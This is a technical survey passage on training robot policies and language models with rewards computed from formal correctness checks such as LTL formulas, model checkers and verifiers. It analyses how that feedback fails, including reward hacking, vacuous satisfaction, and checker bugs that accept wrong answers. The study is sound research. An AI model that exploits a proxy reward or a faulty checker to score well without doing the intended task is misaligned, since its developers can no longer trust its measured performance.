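# Training decision models with feedback from formal correctness checks, and how the feedback fails

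## How a correctness check becomes a training signal

To train a machine learning system on formal correctness checks, a person first writes a *specification*, which defines correct behaviour in a formal language. A program called the *checker* then compares the system's behaviour with the specification, and training uses the result to adjust the system. The checker may be a model checker (which explores the possible runs of a system), a program verifier, a proof checker or a plain test suite. Researchers have used such feedback to train simulated robots, driving planners, and language models that write programs or prove theorems.

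A checker can grade far more attempts than human readers could, and it applies an explicit rule instead of relying on somebody's impression. But training is a search for whatever behaviour the checker accepts, which may include behaviour that nobody wanted. The usual name for this is *reward hacking*, where the measured reward goes up while the system fails to do what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

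### One round of training

The learned model, called the *policy*, chooses actions or produces outputs such as a program or a proof. Each run produces a *trace*, the sequence of states the policy passed through and actions it took. The checker compares the trace or the output with the specification, and its verdict must then be converted into a form that a training algorithm can use. This may be a number to increase (a reward), a number to decrease (a loss), a ranking of two attempts, or a counterexample, which is a specific situation in which the policy violates the specification. The algorithm adjusts the policy slightly, and the next round starts from the adjusted policy.

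Reinforcement learning trains a policy using rewards. For a delivery robot in an office building, the *state* is where the robot is and what it carries, and the *actions* are the moves it can make. After each step, the robot receives a *reward*, which is a number. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, once for every step it lies in the future: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value of a policy is its average return over many runs, and the goal of training is to raise it.

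Suppose reaching the desk gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. A robot that arrives after 10 steps receives a discounted reward of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. One that arrives after 20 steps receives about 0.12. The discount keeps the sum finite on endless runs, but it also favors faster runs, even if the task doesn't call for speed.

### Two rules for the robot

The robot must always avoid the stairs and eventually reach the desk. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for writing such rules as statements about whole traces. Each state in a trace has labels such as "stairs" or "desk". The formula G ¬stairs ("always not stairs") holds if no state in the trace has the label "stairs", and F desk ("eventually desk") holds if at least one state has the label "desk". Two more operators deal with order. X p requires p at the next step, and p U q ("p until q") requires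 q at some point and p at every step before it, as in "stay out of the laboratory until you have the badge". *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) collects 22 recurring robot missions with their LTL formulas, grouped into movement, triggers and avoidance.

A single step onto the stairs permanently breaks the stairs rule. If the robot can keep running forever, nothing it does in a finite time can break the desk rule, because it could still reach the desk later. But training runs end, so *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses a version of the logic for finite traces, in which the desk rule fails if a run ends without a visit to the desk.

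Bacchiani distinguishes four ways to use a formula: as a test applied only after training, as a reward at the end of each run that satisfies it, as extra reward along the way for progress, and as a monitor beside the learner that restricts its actions or adds to its state. The rewards usually come from an automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace and records progress. The choice can matter a great deal. On one grid task where an agent had to visit colours in order, none of Bacchiani's 28 training runs with the end-of-run reward learned to satisfy the formula, even in checks of up to two million episodes. With extra reward for progress, all 28 learned to satisfy the same formula.

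### Updating a language model

For a language model, the "run" is an answer to a prompt. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains the model using an automatic checker's verdicts as the reward. A common algorithm for it is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model. The model writes several answers to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and each answer gets a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, applies to every token (word fragment) of the answer. Training makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely. If a checker accepts two answers out of eight, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer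 then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the checker accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the verdicts on that question. To keep changes to the model small, the algorithm limits how much credit one update gives for changing a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

*DeepSeekMath* took its scores from a learned reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the same formula with a 0-or-1 verdict as the score. Some quirks come from the algorithm rather than the checker. The original objective divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short wrong one. *OR Else* (2026) mentions later work that found and corrected a bias towards longer answers.

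Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), needs only pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Earlier methods fitted a reward model to such rankings and then ran reinforcement learning against it, whereas DPO trains the policy directly with a single loss. Let a be the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under a frozen reference model, and let b be the same quantity for the rejected answer. The loss for the pair is −log σ(β(a − b)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly get the most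 weight, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. Their rankings came from people, but a checker can also supply them by ranking an answer that passes above one that fails.

In its basic form, DPO learns from pairs of answers that the starting model wrote before training, whereas GRPO keeps sampling from the model as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* compared old and fresh samples for a simpler method, fine-tuning on correct answers only. Fresh samples made little difference early in training but gave clearly better results later. They probably both help and hurt with reward hacking, because a policy that keeps submitting new answers to a checker gets more corrections but also more chances to produce something the checker wrongly accepts.

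### What acceptance means

When a checker accepts a behaviour, the behaviour is correct only relative to the written specification and the stated assumptions. In Bacchiani's words, a policy that satisfies its specification has passed "a test, not an assurance argument". A robot whose route satisfies both rules on a floor plan may still drop the parcel, because neither rule mentions a parcel, or fall down a staircase that the plan leaves out.

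A robot can pass the check most easily by standing still in the corridor. This satisfies the stairs rule and every other "always avoid" rule, such as those about wet floors, glass doors or people's feet. The stairs rule can be written as "whenever the robot moves, it does not move onto the stairs", and a robot that never moves never meets the condition. Satisfying a conditional rule only because its condition never arises is called *vacuous satisfaction*.

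The desk rule gets the robot moving, but it doesn't solve the general problem, because any conditional clause in a longer specification can likewise be satisfied just because its condition never occurs. Bacchiani shows this on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The specification had a third clause requiring an agent that steps on an activation square to visit a reset square later. Two eight-step paths reach the goal safely, one through the activation and reset squares and the other avoiding both. Bacchiani distinguishes them by checking whether each path would still satisfy the formula if a reset were impossible. If it would, the path satisfied the third clause only because it never stepped on an activation square.

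He then trained 50 agents for each kind of reward. With a reward only for satisfying the formula, 44 of the 50 left the reset clause idle more often than equally successful agents did on average, with a mean excess of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With extra reward for progress, the mean was 0.17 below the comparison group. Success rates alone would not have shown these differences. On a second task, a taxi with a maintenance rule, every trained agent under every kind of reward avoided the situation that triggers maintenance. Both tasks are tiny worlds with exact solutions, so the figures won't carry over to larger ones, but the results show that agents learn to leave clauses idle in ordinary training, without any special encouragement.

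Opinions differ on how much vacuous passes matter in the older practice of checking fixed designs. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi) says they often indicate a fault in the model, its environment or the property itself. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) cites reports that engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. For a trained policy, avoiding the trigger may even be sensible, but a vacuous pass gives no evidence of how the policy behaves if it occurs anyway. Bacchiani advises adding scenarios that force the trigger to occur.

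### Where an error can enter

A policy can satisfy the check and still do the wrong thing for four different reasons, and the repair is different for each.

- A *specification error*: the specification admits behaviour its author did not want, or forbids behaviour the author did want. "Eventually reach the desk" admits a robot that arrives without the parcel.
- An *environment-model error*: the check runs on a model of the world that differs from the world. The floor plan lacks a staircase that builders added last month.
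- A *checker error*: the checker accepts something that does not meet the specification, or rejects something that does. A bug skips the last state of every trace, so a run that ends on the stairs passes.
- A *translation error*: the reward or loss built from the specification is highest for a policy that does not meet the specification best. The desk pays 1 and touching the stairs costs 0.1, so the robot takes the stairs.

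In that last case, with γ at 0.9 as before, a 10-step route over the stairs gets a reward of 0.35, minus a penalty of about 0.06 if the robot touches the stairs at step 5. The legal 20-step route gets 0.12. The best policy under this reward therefore breaks the rule every time, even though the specification and map are correct and the checker reports every violation.

Specification errors are common even among experts, so having a person check the formula gives less protection than it seems to. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested how people read and write LTL in four rounds over two years, and found that researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to those of learners. *STL* (2023) had people judge systems from temporal-logic specifications, and concluded that such specifications are not inherently readable for humans and that experts are overconfident about their ability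 to read them.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the checker's verdict as a noisy channel, with one rate of wrong acceptances and another of wrong rejections, and corrects the training for both. These corrections improved results under synthetic and real verifier noise. The random-noise model is limited because a bug that accepts one particular wrong answer accepts it every time. Training will make that answer more frequent, so the rate of wrong acceptances may change as the policy learns.

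### When a proxy reward is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) began the mathematical theory of translation errors. It compares two reward functions in the same environment. The true reward ranks policies as the designer would, and the proxy is the reward used in training. The pair is *hackable* relative to a given set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, where π′ has a higher value than π under the proxy but a lower value under the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy value can never lower the true value.

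One example is a cleaning robot with three rooms, attic, bedroom and kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning the other two is worth more. The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can decide at random whether to clean a room. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else is worth 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward, while one that always cleans just the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

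Their first theorem generalises the coin toss. It assumes finitely many states, all of them reachable, finitely many actions (at least two), and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an *open set*, which means that around some policy in it, every small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all stochastic policies qualifies. Then any two reward functions that are unhackable, and of which neither is *trivial* (giving all policies the same value), must rank all the policies identically. So a proxy over all stochastic policies is safe only if it is useless or already orders policies exactly as the true reward does. (The abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.)

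A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits. Value is therefore linear in the visit counts, and an open set of policies fills out a solid region of possible visit counts. If the values under two reward functions increase in even slightly different directions in that region, some step raises one and lowers the other. The policies at the two ends of that step are a hackable pair.

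Considering only policies close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem, because both sets still contain open sets. Considering only a finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, does avoid it. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition, which the proof had used without stating, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The result guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, not that a given proxy is safe. The attic-only reward, for example, is hackable even on a set of just eight deterministic policies.

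The theory is incomplete for infinite sets of policies that contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues give one such set that allows an unhackable simplification of the true reward and another on which the same simplification fails. A neural network with fewer parameters than there are action probabilities to set can reach only a thin slice of the space of policies, which contains no open set. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether an unhackable simplification exists for most networks that people train.

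*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a parallel result for errors in the environment model. Suppose two models share the same reward but differ in their predictions. On any set of policies that contains an open set, they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, unless they rank all policies alike or one of them is trivial. Here even finite sets offer no general guarantee against such reversals, but the size of the reversals can be bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the models' predictions differ by at most δ for any state and action, no two policies are reversed by more than about δ/(1 − γ)² in both models at once. For δ = 0.001, this bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.9, where returns can reach 10, and 10 at γ = 0.99, where returns can reach 100. Actual reversals may be much smaller, but the same model error can allow larger ones when the policy plans further ahead.

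*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition of an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues themselves describe it as "arguably too strict". A single misordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny and training is unlikely to reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues also note that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. As evidence of how often hacking occurs, they cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues trained on hand-built proxy rewards in nine settings and found hacking in five.

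## Rewards computed from linear temporal logic

A hand-written reward can easily rank policies wrongly. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to avoid this by using a fixed procedure to compute the reward from an LTL formula. They want the policy that earns the most reward to be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. An early procedure from 2014 fails to achieve this in a world of four cells. Later procedures achieve it, but those that use discounted rewards do so only if the discount factor is close enough to 1, and how close depends on probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

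### From formula to reward

The environment here is a *Markov decision process* (MDP) with finitely many states and actions. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The learner is given the states and actions but not the probabilities, so it has to try actions and observe which states follow.

Suppose the delivery robot now has to keep returning to the desk forever and still never touch the stairs. The formula is (G F desk) ∧ (G ¬stairs). The first half, "always eventually desk", holds if the trace contains infinitely many visits to the desk.

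A translation program turns the formula into an automaton. This one needs only two states, "safe" and "trap". It starts in "safe", moves to "trap" when it reads the label "stairs", and never leaves "trap". Each time it reads "desk" while in "safe", it makes an *accepting* transition. The automaton accepts a trace if it makes accepting transitions infinitely often, which is the *Büchi condition*. (Some authors mark states as accepting instead of transitions. The argument stays the same.)

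The next step is to combine the automaton with the environment. Each state of this *product* pairs an environment state with an automaton state, such as (corridor, safe) or (corridor, trap), and each move of the robot updates both. The robot can then behave differently in the same corridor depending on what has happened so far.

An example in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows why the reward needs the second half of the pair. A car must visit a petrol station exactly once. At home it can stay put or drive to the station, and from the station it can only drive home. Suppose the reward depends only on the current move, and a policy's score is its long-run average reward per step. A car that makes the one required trip spends the rest of the time at home, so its average equals the reward for staying at home, which is also the average for a car that never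 leaves. No choice of rewards can separate the two, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A counter with three values (no visits, one visit, more than one) solves the problem, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for staying at home only while the counter is at one.

Finally, the designer assigns rewards to the product's transitions, usually a positive number for each accepting transition and zero for the rest, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the product. A common choice is *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of future reward for each state and action and updates it after each step.

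### Rabin automata and a four-cell counterexample

Deterministic Büchi automata can't express some LTL formulas, such as F G charger ("eventually always at the charger"), because they read the trace step by step, and the steps read so far don't determine whether the robot will leave the charger again. Deterministic *Rabin automata* can express every LTL formula. They have a list of pairs of sets of transitions, (B₀, G₀), (B₁, G₁) and so on, and accept a trace if, for at least one pair (Bᵢ, Gᵢ), the trace uses transitions in Gᵢ infinitely often and transitions in Bᵢ only finitely often.

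In 2014 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used Rabin automata to compute rewards. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes the scheme and shows where it fails. (Omega-regular objectives are a somewhat larger class than LTL formulas.) Each Rabin pair gets its own reward function, with a positive reward for transitions in that pair's G and a penalty for transitions in its B. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for one of these reward functions, with a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1, every policy that maximises the reward also satisfies the formula with probability 1.

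Hahn and colleagues refute this with a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner and has two actions. "Rest" leaves it where it is, and "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and otherwise to the other cell in its column. The two cells next to the start are labeled g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner is labeled b. The formula is (F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b, which requires the agent to settle in one of the two good cells and never enter the bad one. The agent can easily satisfy it by going once, which takes it to a good cell either way, and then resting there forever.

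But the automaton has one Rabin pair for settling in g₀ and another for settling in g₁, so the designer must choose one of two rewards. Under the g₀ reward, an agent that lands in g₁ gets no reward for staying there, so the best policy is to leave and try again, at the risk of entering the bad cell. With p = 1/2, this policy's chance of success v satisfies v = 1/2 + v/4, since the agent reaches g₀ at once half the time and returns to the start a quarter of the time. That gives v = 2/3, and by symmetry the g₁ reward also gives 2/3. For general p, Hahn and colleagues give 1/(2 − p) for one pair and 1/(1 + p) for the other, both below 1.

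This is purely a translation error. The formula and the automaton are both correct, but the scheme splits an "or" into two rewards, neither of which expresses the "or".

Hahn and colleagues also found a problem that arises with just one pair whose B is empty. In their example, one action guarantees success, while another risks failure but can lead to states where accepting transitions occur more often. If the chance of reaching those states is above one half, the policy with the highest average reward takes the risky action. This happens because a sum or average of rewards depends on how frequently accepting transitions occur, whereas an LTL formula of this type only requires them to occur infinitely often.

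### Letting the policy choose the branch

To remove the choice between pairs, Hahn and colleagues switched to *limit-deterministic Büchi automata*. Such an automaton starts in a part with no accepting transitions and can make a one-way jump to a deterministic part that contains all the accepting transitions. In the product, the jump becomes an extra action that the policy can take without moving in the world.

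The automaton for the four-cell grid has one jump for "from now on always g₀" and one for "from now on always g₁". The agent goes once and, after landing, takes the matching jump. The same reward covers accepting transitions in both branches, so nobody has to choose between g₀ and g₁ before training. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares the jump to a guess about the future. The agent can't take back a wrong guess within a run, but it can guess differently in the next one.

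Not every automaton with choices is suitable, because the right choice in a general Büchi automaton may depend on later events, and a policy has to choose before they happen. Automata that avoid this problem in every MDP are called *good-for-MDPs*. According to *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022), it is now easy to turn a deterministic Rabin automaton into a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton, so the older approach of using Rabin automata is workable again with one extra conversion. The limit-deterministic type is still in use. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adopts it after noting that Rabin automata and general Büchi automata each cause difficulties in reinforcement learning.

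But a better automaton doesn't solve the problem of frequency. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) discuss an earlier proposal to give a fixed reward at every accepting state of a limit-deterministic automaton. They note that with a discount factor below 1, the policy that maximises this reward is not always the best at satisfying the formula.

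### When frequent visits outweigh likely success

A choice between two actions shows how large the error can be. Action A leads with probability 0.9 to a loop that visits an accepting state every 10 steps, and action B leads with probability 0.6 to a loop that visits one at every step. If a run reaches neither loop, it fails and earns nothing. The formula requires infinitely many visits, which either loop provides, so the designer wants A because it is more likely to satisfy the formula.

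With a reward of 1 per visit, A is worth 0.9 × γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰) and B is worth 0.6 × γ/(1 − γ). These values are about 0.48 for A and 5.4 for B at γ = 0.9, and about 89.5 and 599 at γ = 0.999. Raising γ further doesn't help, because the ratio of the two values approaches the ratio of average visits per step, which is 0.09 for A and 0.6 for B. A learner that maximises this reward perfectly has an excellent reward curve, but it picks B and fails four times as often as it would with A.

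Hahn and colleagues fix this by giving a reward at most once per run. After each accepting transition, the run moves with a small probability 1 − ζ to a special goal state, which gives an undiscounted reward of 1. A run that keeps making accepting transitions eventually reaches the goal state, whether it makes them at every step or every tenth step. So A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.6.

A run that eventually fails can still take accepting transitions first, and each gives it some chance of reaching the goal state. This error raises a policy's value by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the average number of accepting transitions the policy makes before it settles into its final loop. With ζ close enough to 1, the error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so maximising the reward maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

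Hahn and colleagues ran this on 21 small models, the largest with 122 states, and a model checker with full access to the probabilities confirmed the learned values. They used one of the models, with 41 states, to show what happens when ζ is too low. The agent chooses between two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a loop that has none. The other has accepting transitions only in its final loop. For low ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains equally, and a policy that picked between them at random satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, that probability jumped to 1.

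### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues point out that Q-learning without a discount can settle on wrong values. For example, if every estimate starts at 1, the algorithm can't lower any of them. So they use two discount factors. At an accepting state, the reward is 1 − g and the discount factor is g. At every other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is much closer to 1 than g is.

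In B's loop every state is accepting, so the rewards add up to (1 − g)(1 + g + g² + …) = 1, and B is worth about 0.60. In A's loop, each of the nine steps between visits to the accepting state discounts later rewards by only a factor of γ, so the value v at that state satisfies v = (1 − g) + gγ⁹v. With g = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, v is about 0.99, and A is worth about 0.89. Both values are now close to the probabilities of success, and A's is higher.

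The discount factor γ has to be very close to 1 for this to work. At γ = 0.999, the same scheme still puts B first:

| Reward | Discount factors | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per visit | 0.9 everywhere | 0.48 | 5.4 |
| 1 per visit | 0.999 everywhere | 89.5 | 599 |
| 1 − g per visit | g = 0.99, 0.999 elsewhere | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 1 − g per visit | g = 0.99, 0.99999 elsewhere | 0.89 | 0.60 |

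Bozkurt and colleagues prove that as γ and g approach 1, the value of any policy from any state of the product approaches the probability that the policy visits accepting states infinitely often. This requires γ to approach 1 so much faster than g that (1 − γ)/(1 − g) approaches 0. The proof treats failing and succeeding runs separately. A run that fails collects only finitely many rewards of 1 − g, and their total approaches 0 as g approaches 1. A run that succeeds loses a little value in the steps between visits, and this loss vanishes as the ratio approaches 0.

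So there is a threshold below 1 above which the policy with the highest value also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. A finite product has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap between their distinct success probabilities. Once every policy's value is within half that gap of its true success probability, a policy with a lower success probability can't have the highest value.

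The theorem gives no way to find the threshold without knowing the environment. If A's loop visits its accepting state every 1,000 steps instead of every 10, A's value at g = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 is only about 0.45, and B again has the higher value.

Bozkurt and colleagues used these two discount factors in experiments with Q-learning, training for 100,000 episodes on grids of 20 cells. The robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. In the first task, it must settle in a cell labelled a or b and never enter a cell labelled c. The automaton has 4 states, and the product has 80. The shortest route from one corner enters an unsafe cell with probability 0.2, so the learned policy takes a longer route that reaches safety with probability 1. Most of the estimated probabilities were accurate, but the estimates for two cells were noisy because runs from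 those cells ended with a return of either 1 or 0.

In the second task, a robot must keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if it wakes the baby. The formula for this task has six clauses and its automaton has 47 states, which gives 940 states in the product. The learned policy moves between the baby and the charger as intended. Standing still at the charger violates the formula, though it would satisfy a list of "never" rules. One clause says that after charging, the robot must not visit the adult until it reaches the baby, and "until" requires that it does reach the baby.

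However, the formula has no label for a baby that has woken up, so it uses two consecutive steps in the baby's cell as a stand-in. This is correct in this grid because the robot stays in the cell only when it hits the wall and wakes the baby. In a real nursery, a robot with a jammed wheel would also stay there, and it would call the adult even if the baby were asleep.

On grids this small the loops are short, so neither task puts much strain on the choice of discount factors.

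### What no discounted reward can do

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward can remove the need for a threshold. In their setting, the designer knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities, and has to choose a reward and a discount factor. The goal is that, whatever the probabilities are, the policies that maximise the reward have the highest possible chance of satisfying the formula. No choice achieves this, even for the simple formula F desk.

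Suppose the robot can take one of two routes. The first reaches the desk in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a locked room. On the second, the robot waits for a lift that comes with probability 0.001 at each step and takes it to the desk. The lift is the better choice for F desk, because it eventually comes with probability 1. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 0.89 for the first route and 0.09 for the lift. A discount factor close enough to 1 ranks this lift higher, but a slower lift could still rank below the first route.

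The general proof works for any discounted reward, including one that depends on the run's whole history. If the direct route always works and the lift never comes, any acceptable reward must give the direct route a higher value, by some definite margin. Now suppose that the lift does come and the direct route does fail, but both extremely rarely. A discounted sum depends almost entirely on its early part, so the two values barely change and the direct route still has the higher one. But the direct route is now the worse choice, because only the lift is certain to get the robot to the desk.

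The schemes of Hahn and Bozkurt don't contradict this, because each is a family of rewards with a parameter to set. Alur and colleagues note that the right value depends on the transition probabilities, and that in practice people use a large default and hope it is large enough.

Near-perfect training may not help either. Suppose the robot stands in a spot from which it slips onto the stairs with probability δ at each step. If δ is exactly 0, standing there satisfies G ¬stairs with probability 1. If δ is one in a billion, the robot eventually slips, so that probability is 0. Discounted values, by contrast, change only a little when the environment changes a little. Alur and colleagues use this mismatch to show that no step-by-step translation into discounted rewards is *robust*. In some environments, a policy can come as close as you like to the best discounted reward and still be far from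 the best for the formula.

### What no learner can guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask how much experience a learner needs before it can guarantee a good policy. This question would remain even if the learner had a perfect reward.

Yang and colleagues use the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) standard of learning. For any ε and δ, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and it may not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. "The light is on now and at the next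 step" meets this condition, but F goal and G ¬trap do not because no fixed number of steps is always enough for either.

The proof uses two environments, each with a state where the agent chooses between two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. In the second, the actions are swapped. If an action leads to neither the goal nor the trap, the agent stays in the same state and can try again. Always choosing the action that can lead to the goal therefore reaches it with probability 1, while always choosing the other action reaches the trap with probability 1.

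Until the agent has seen a move out of the waiting state, it can't tell the two environments apart. Any policy it chooses has success probabilities in the two environments that add up to 1, so it can't be nearly optimal in both. After N tries, the chance that the agent has seen no such move is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. From this, Yang and colleagues derive that the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 15 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No finite number is enough for every p. For the other formulas that can't be decided in any fixed number of steps, Yang and colleagues choose the labels in a similar pair of environments so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the goal.

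They also tested existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt, on environments of this type. They used the formula F goal, five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001, and up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance rose steeply as p fell. Someone training in an unknown environment doesn't know which value of p applies, so a long training run doesn't prove that the policy is good.

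Alur and colleagues independently proved that PAC learning is impossible for safety formulas such as G ¬trap. Both results concern the worst case, and many real environments will have no decisive event as unlikely as one in a million. Still, algorithms for ordinary discounted rewards do meet the PAC standard, because events very late in a run add almost nothing to the total. A person who writes "never" in a specification usually means to rule out those late events too.

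### Ways around the limits

The simplest response is to put a deadline in the formula. "Reach the desk within 500 steps" is always settled as true or false after 500 steps, so it is learnable by Yang and colleagues' theorem. Plain LTL can't express such time limits compactly, since "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 terms, but researchers have designed shorter notations.

Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, use episodes of bounded length without discounting. The agent gets a fixed reward once, when the automaton first reaches an accepting state, which it then never leaves. The expected return is therefore the fixed reward times the probability of success, so it ranks policies correctly in every environment, and nobody has to guess a threshold. Because the agent rarely earns this reward early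 in training, Balakrishnan and colleagues add *potential-based shaping*, extra reward for progress that leaves the best policies unchanged.

The designer has to choose the deadline as part of the specification, and can choose wrongly. The slow lift has a 0.39 probability of coming within 500 steps, so a robot with that deadline should take the route that has a one-in-ten chance of ending in the locked room. This is the right decision if the parcel is urgent, but if the designer picked 500 only to make training possible, a specification error has replaced the translation error.

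Discounted logics make a similar trade-off. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator applies only up to a random time limit drawn from a geometric distribution. This makes discounting part of the formula's meaning, but "eventually" then means "before the time limit". Yang and colleagues conjectured that schemes like Bozkurt's are PAC-learnable if the discount factors stay fixed, since the learner then pursues a relaxed version of the formula. They left open whether geometric LTL is learnable.

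Knowing something about the environment also helps. In a 2014 method by Brázdil and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, the user declares the smallest transition probability that can occur, and the learner then has a PAC guarantee. This rules out the hard cases in the proof, because p can no longer be arbitrarily small. A simulator's developer can look this number up. For a real building it's a guess, and if the true minimum is lower, the guarantee rests on an environment-model error. Another option is a weaker guarantee. A 2019 method by Ashok and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues also cite, covers "eventually" formulas and works within a time budget that the user sets. It returns a policy and a bound on how far that policy is from the best, but the bound can be as large as 1, which is uninformative.

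Average reward is a possible replacement for discounted reward because it counts late steps as much as early ones. Alur and colleagues show that it works for reachability and safety, with rewards from a small automaton that reads only the labels. For "infinitely often b", no such automaton works in every environment. A run can visit b infinitely often but so rarely that its average reward is barely higher than that of a run that never visits b. A slightly riskier action that leads to frequent visits then scores higher. Alur and colleagues left open whether a reward designed for the particular states and actions could do better.

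*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* showed in 2024 that this is possible for every LTL formula if the reward has a finite memory. In the simpler version, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The designer finds closed regions of the product in which a run can stay forever and keep making accepting transitions, and fixes one action for each state in them. The agent earns 1 per step while it follows the fixed actions in one of these regions, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on how often accepting transitions occur, so in the worked example A averages 0.9 and B averages 0.6. Without fixed actions, a region may also contain loops with no accepting transitions, where an agent could collect the reward without satisfying the formula. A more elaborate version doesn't require the designer to know which transitions are possible.

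The same work gives a learning algorithm for average rewards. The algorithm approximately solves a series of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1, and its policies converge to an optimal policy in every finite MDP. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) likewise combines average rewards with good-for-MDPs Büchi automata, for tasks that never end.

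Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out guarantees after a finite number of samples, but it is compatible with convergence in the limit. The average-reward construction removes the translation error, but an engineer who stops training after a million steps still can't tell from the theory how good the policy is. Hahn and colleagues could evaluate their learned policies with a model checker because they had the exact transition probabilities of their 21 models.

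## Reward machines and extra reward for subgoals

A robot rewarded only for finishing its task may learn nothing, even if the reward ranks policies correctly, because a robot that moves at random may never finish. In Bacchiani's colour task, agents learned only with extra reward for progress. But extra reward can change which policy earns the most, and then the robot learns to collect the extra reward instead of doing the task.

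### A finite machine that pays rewards

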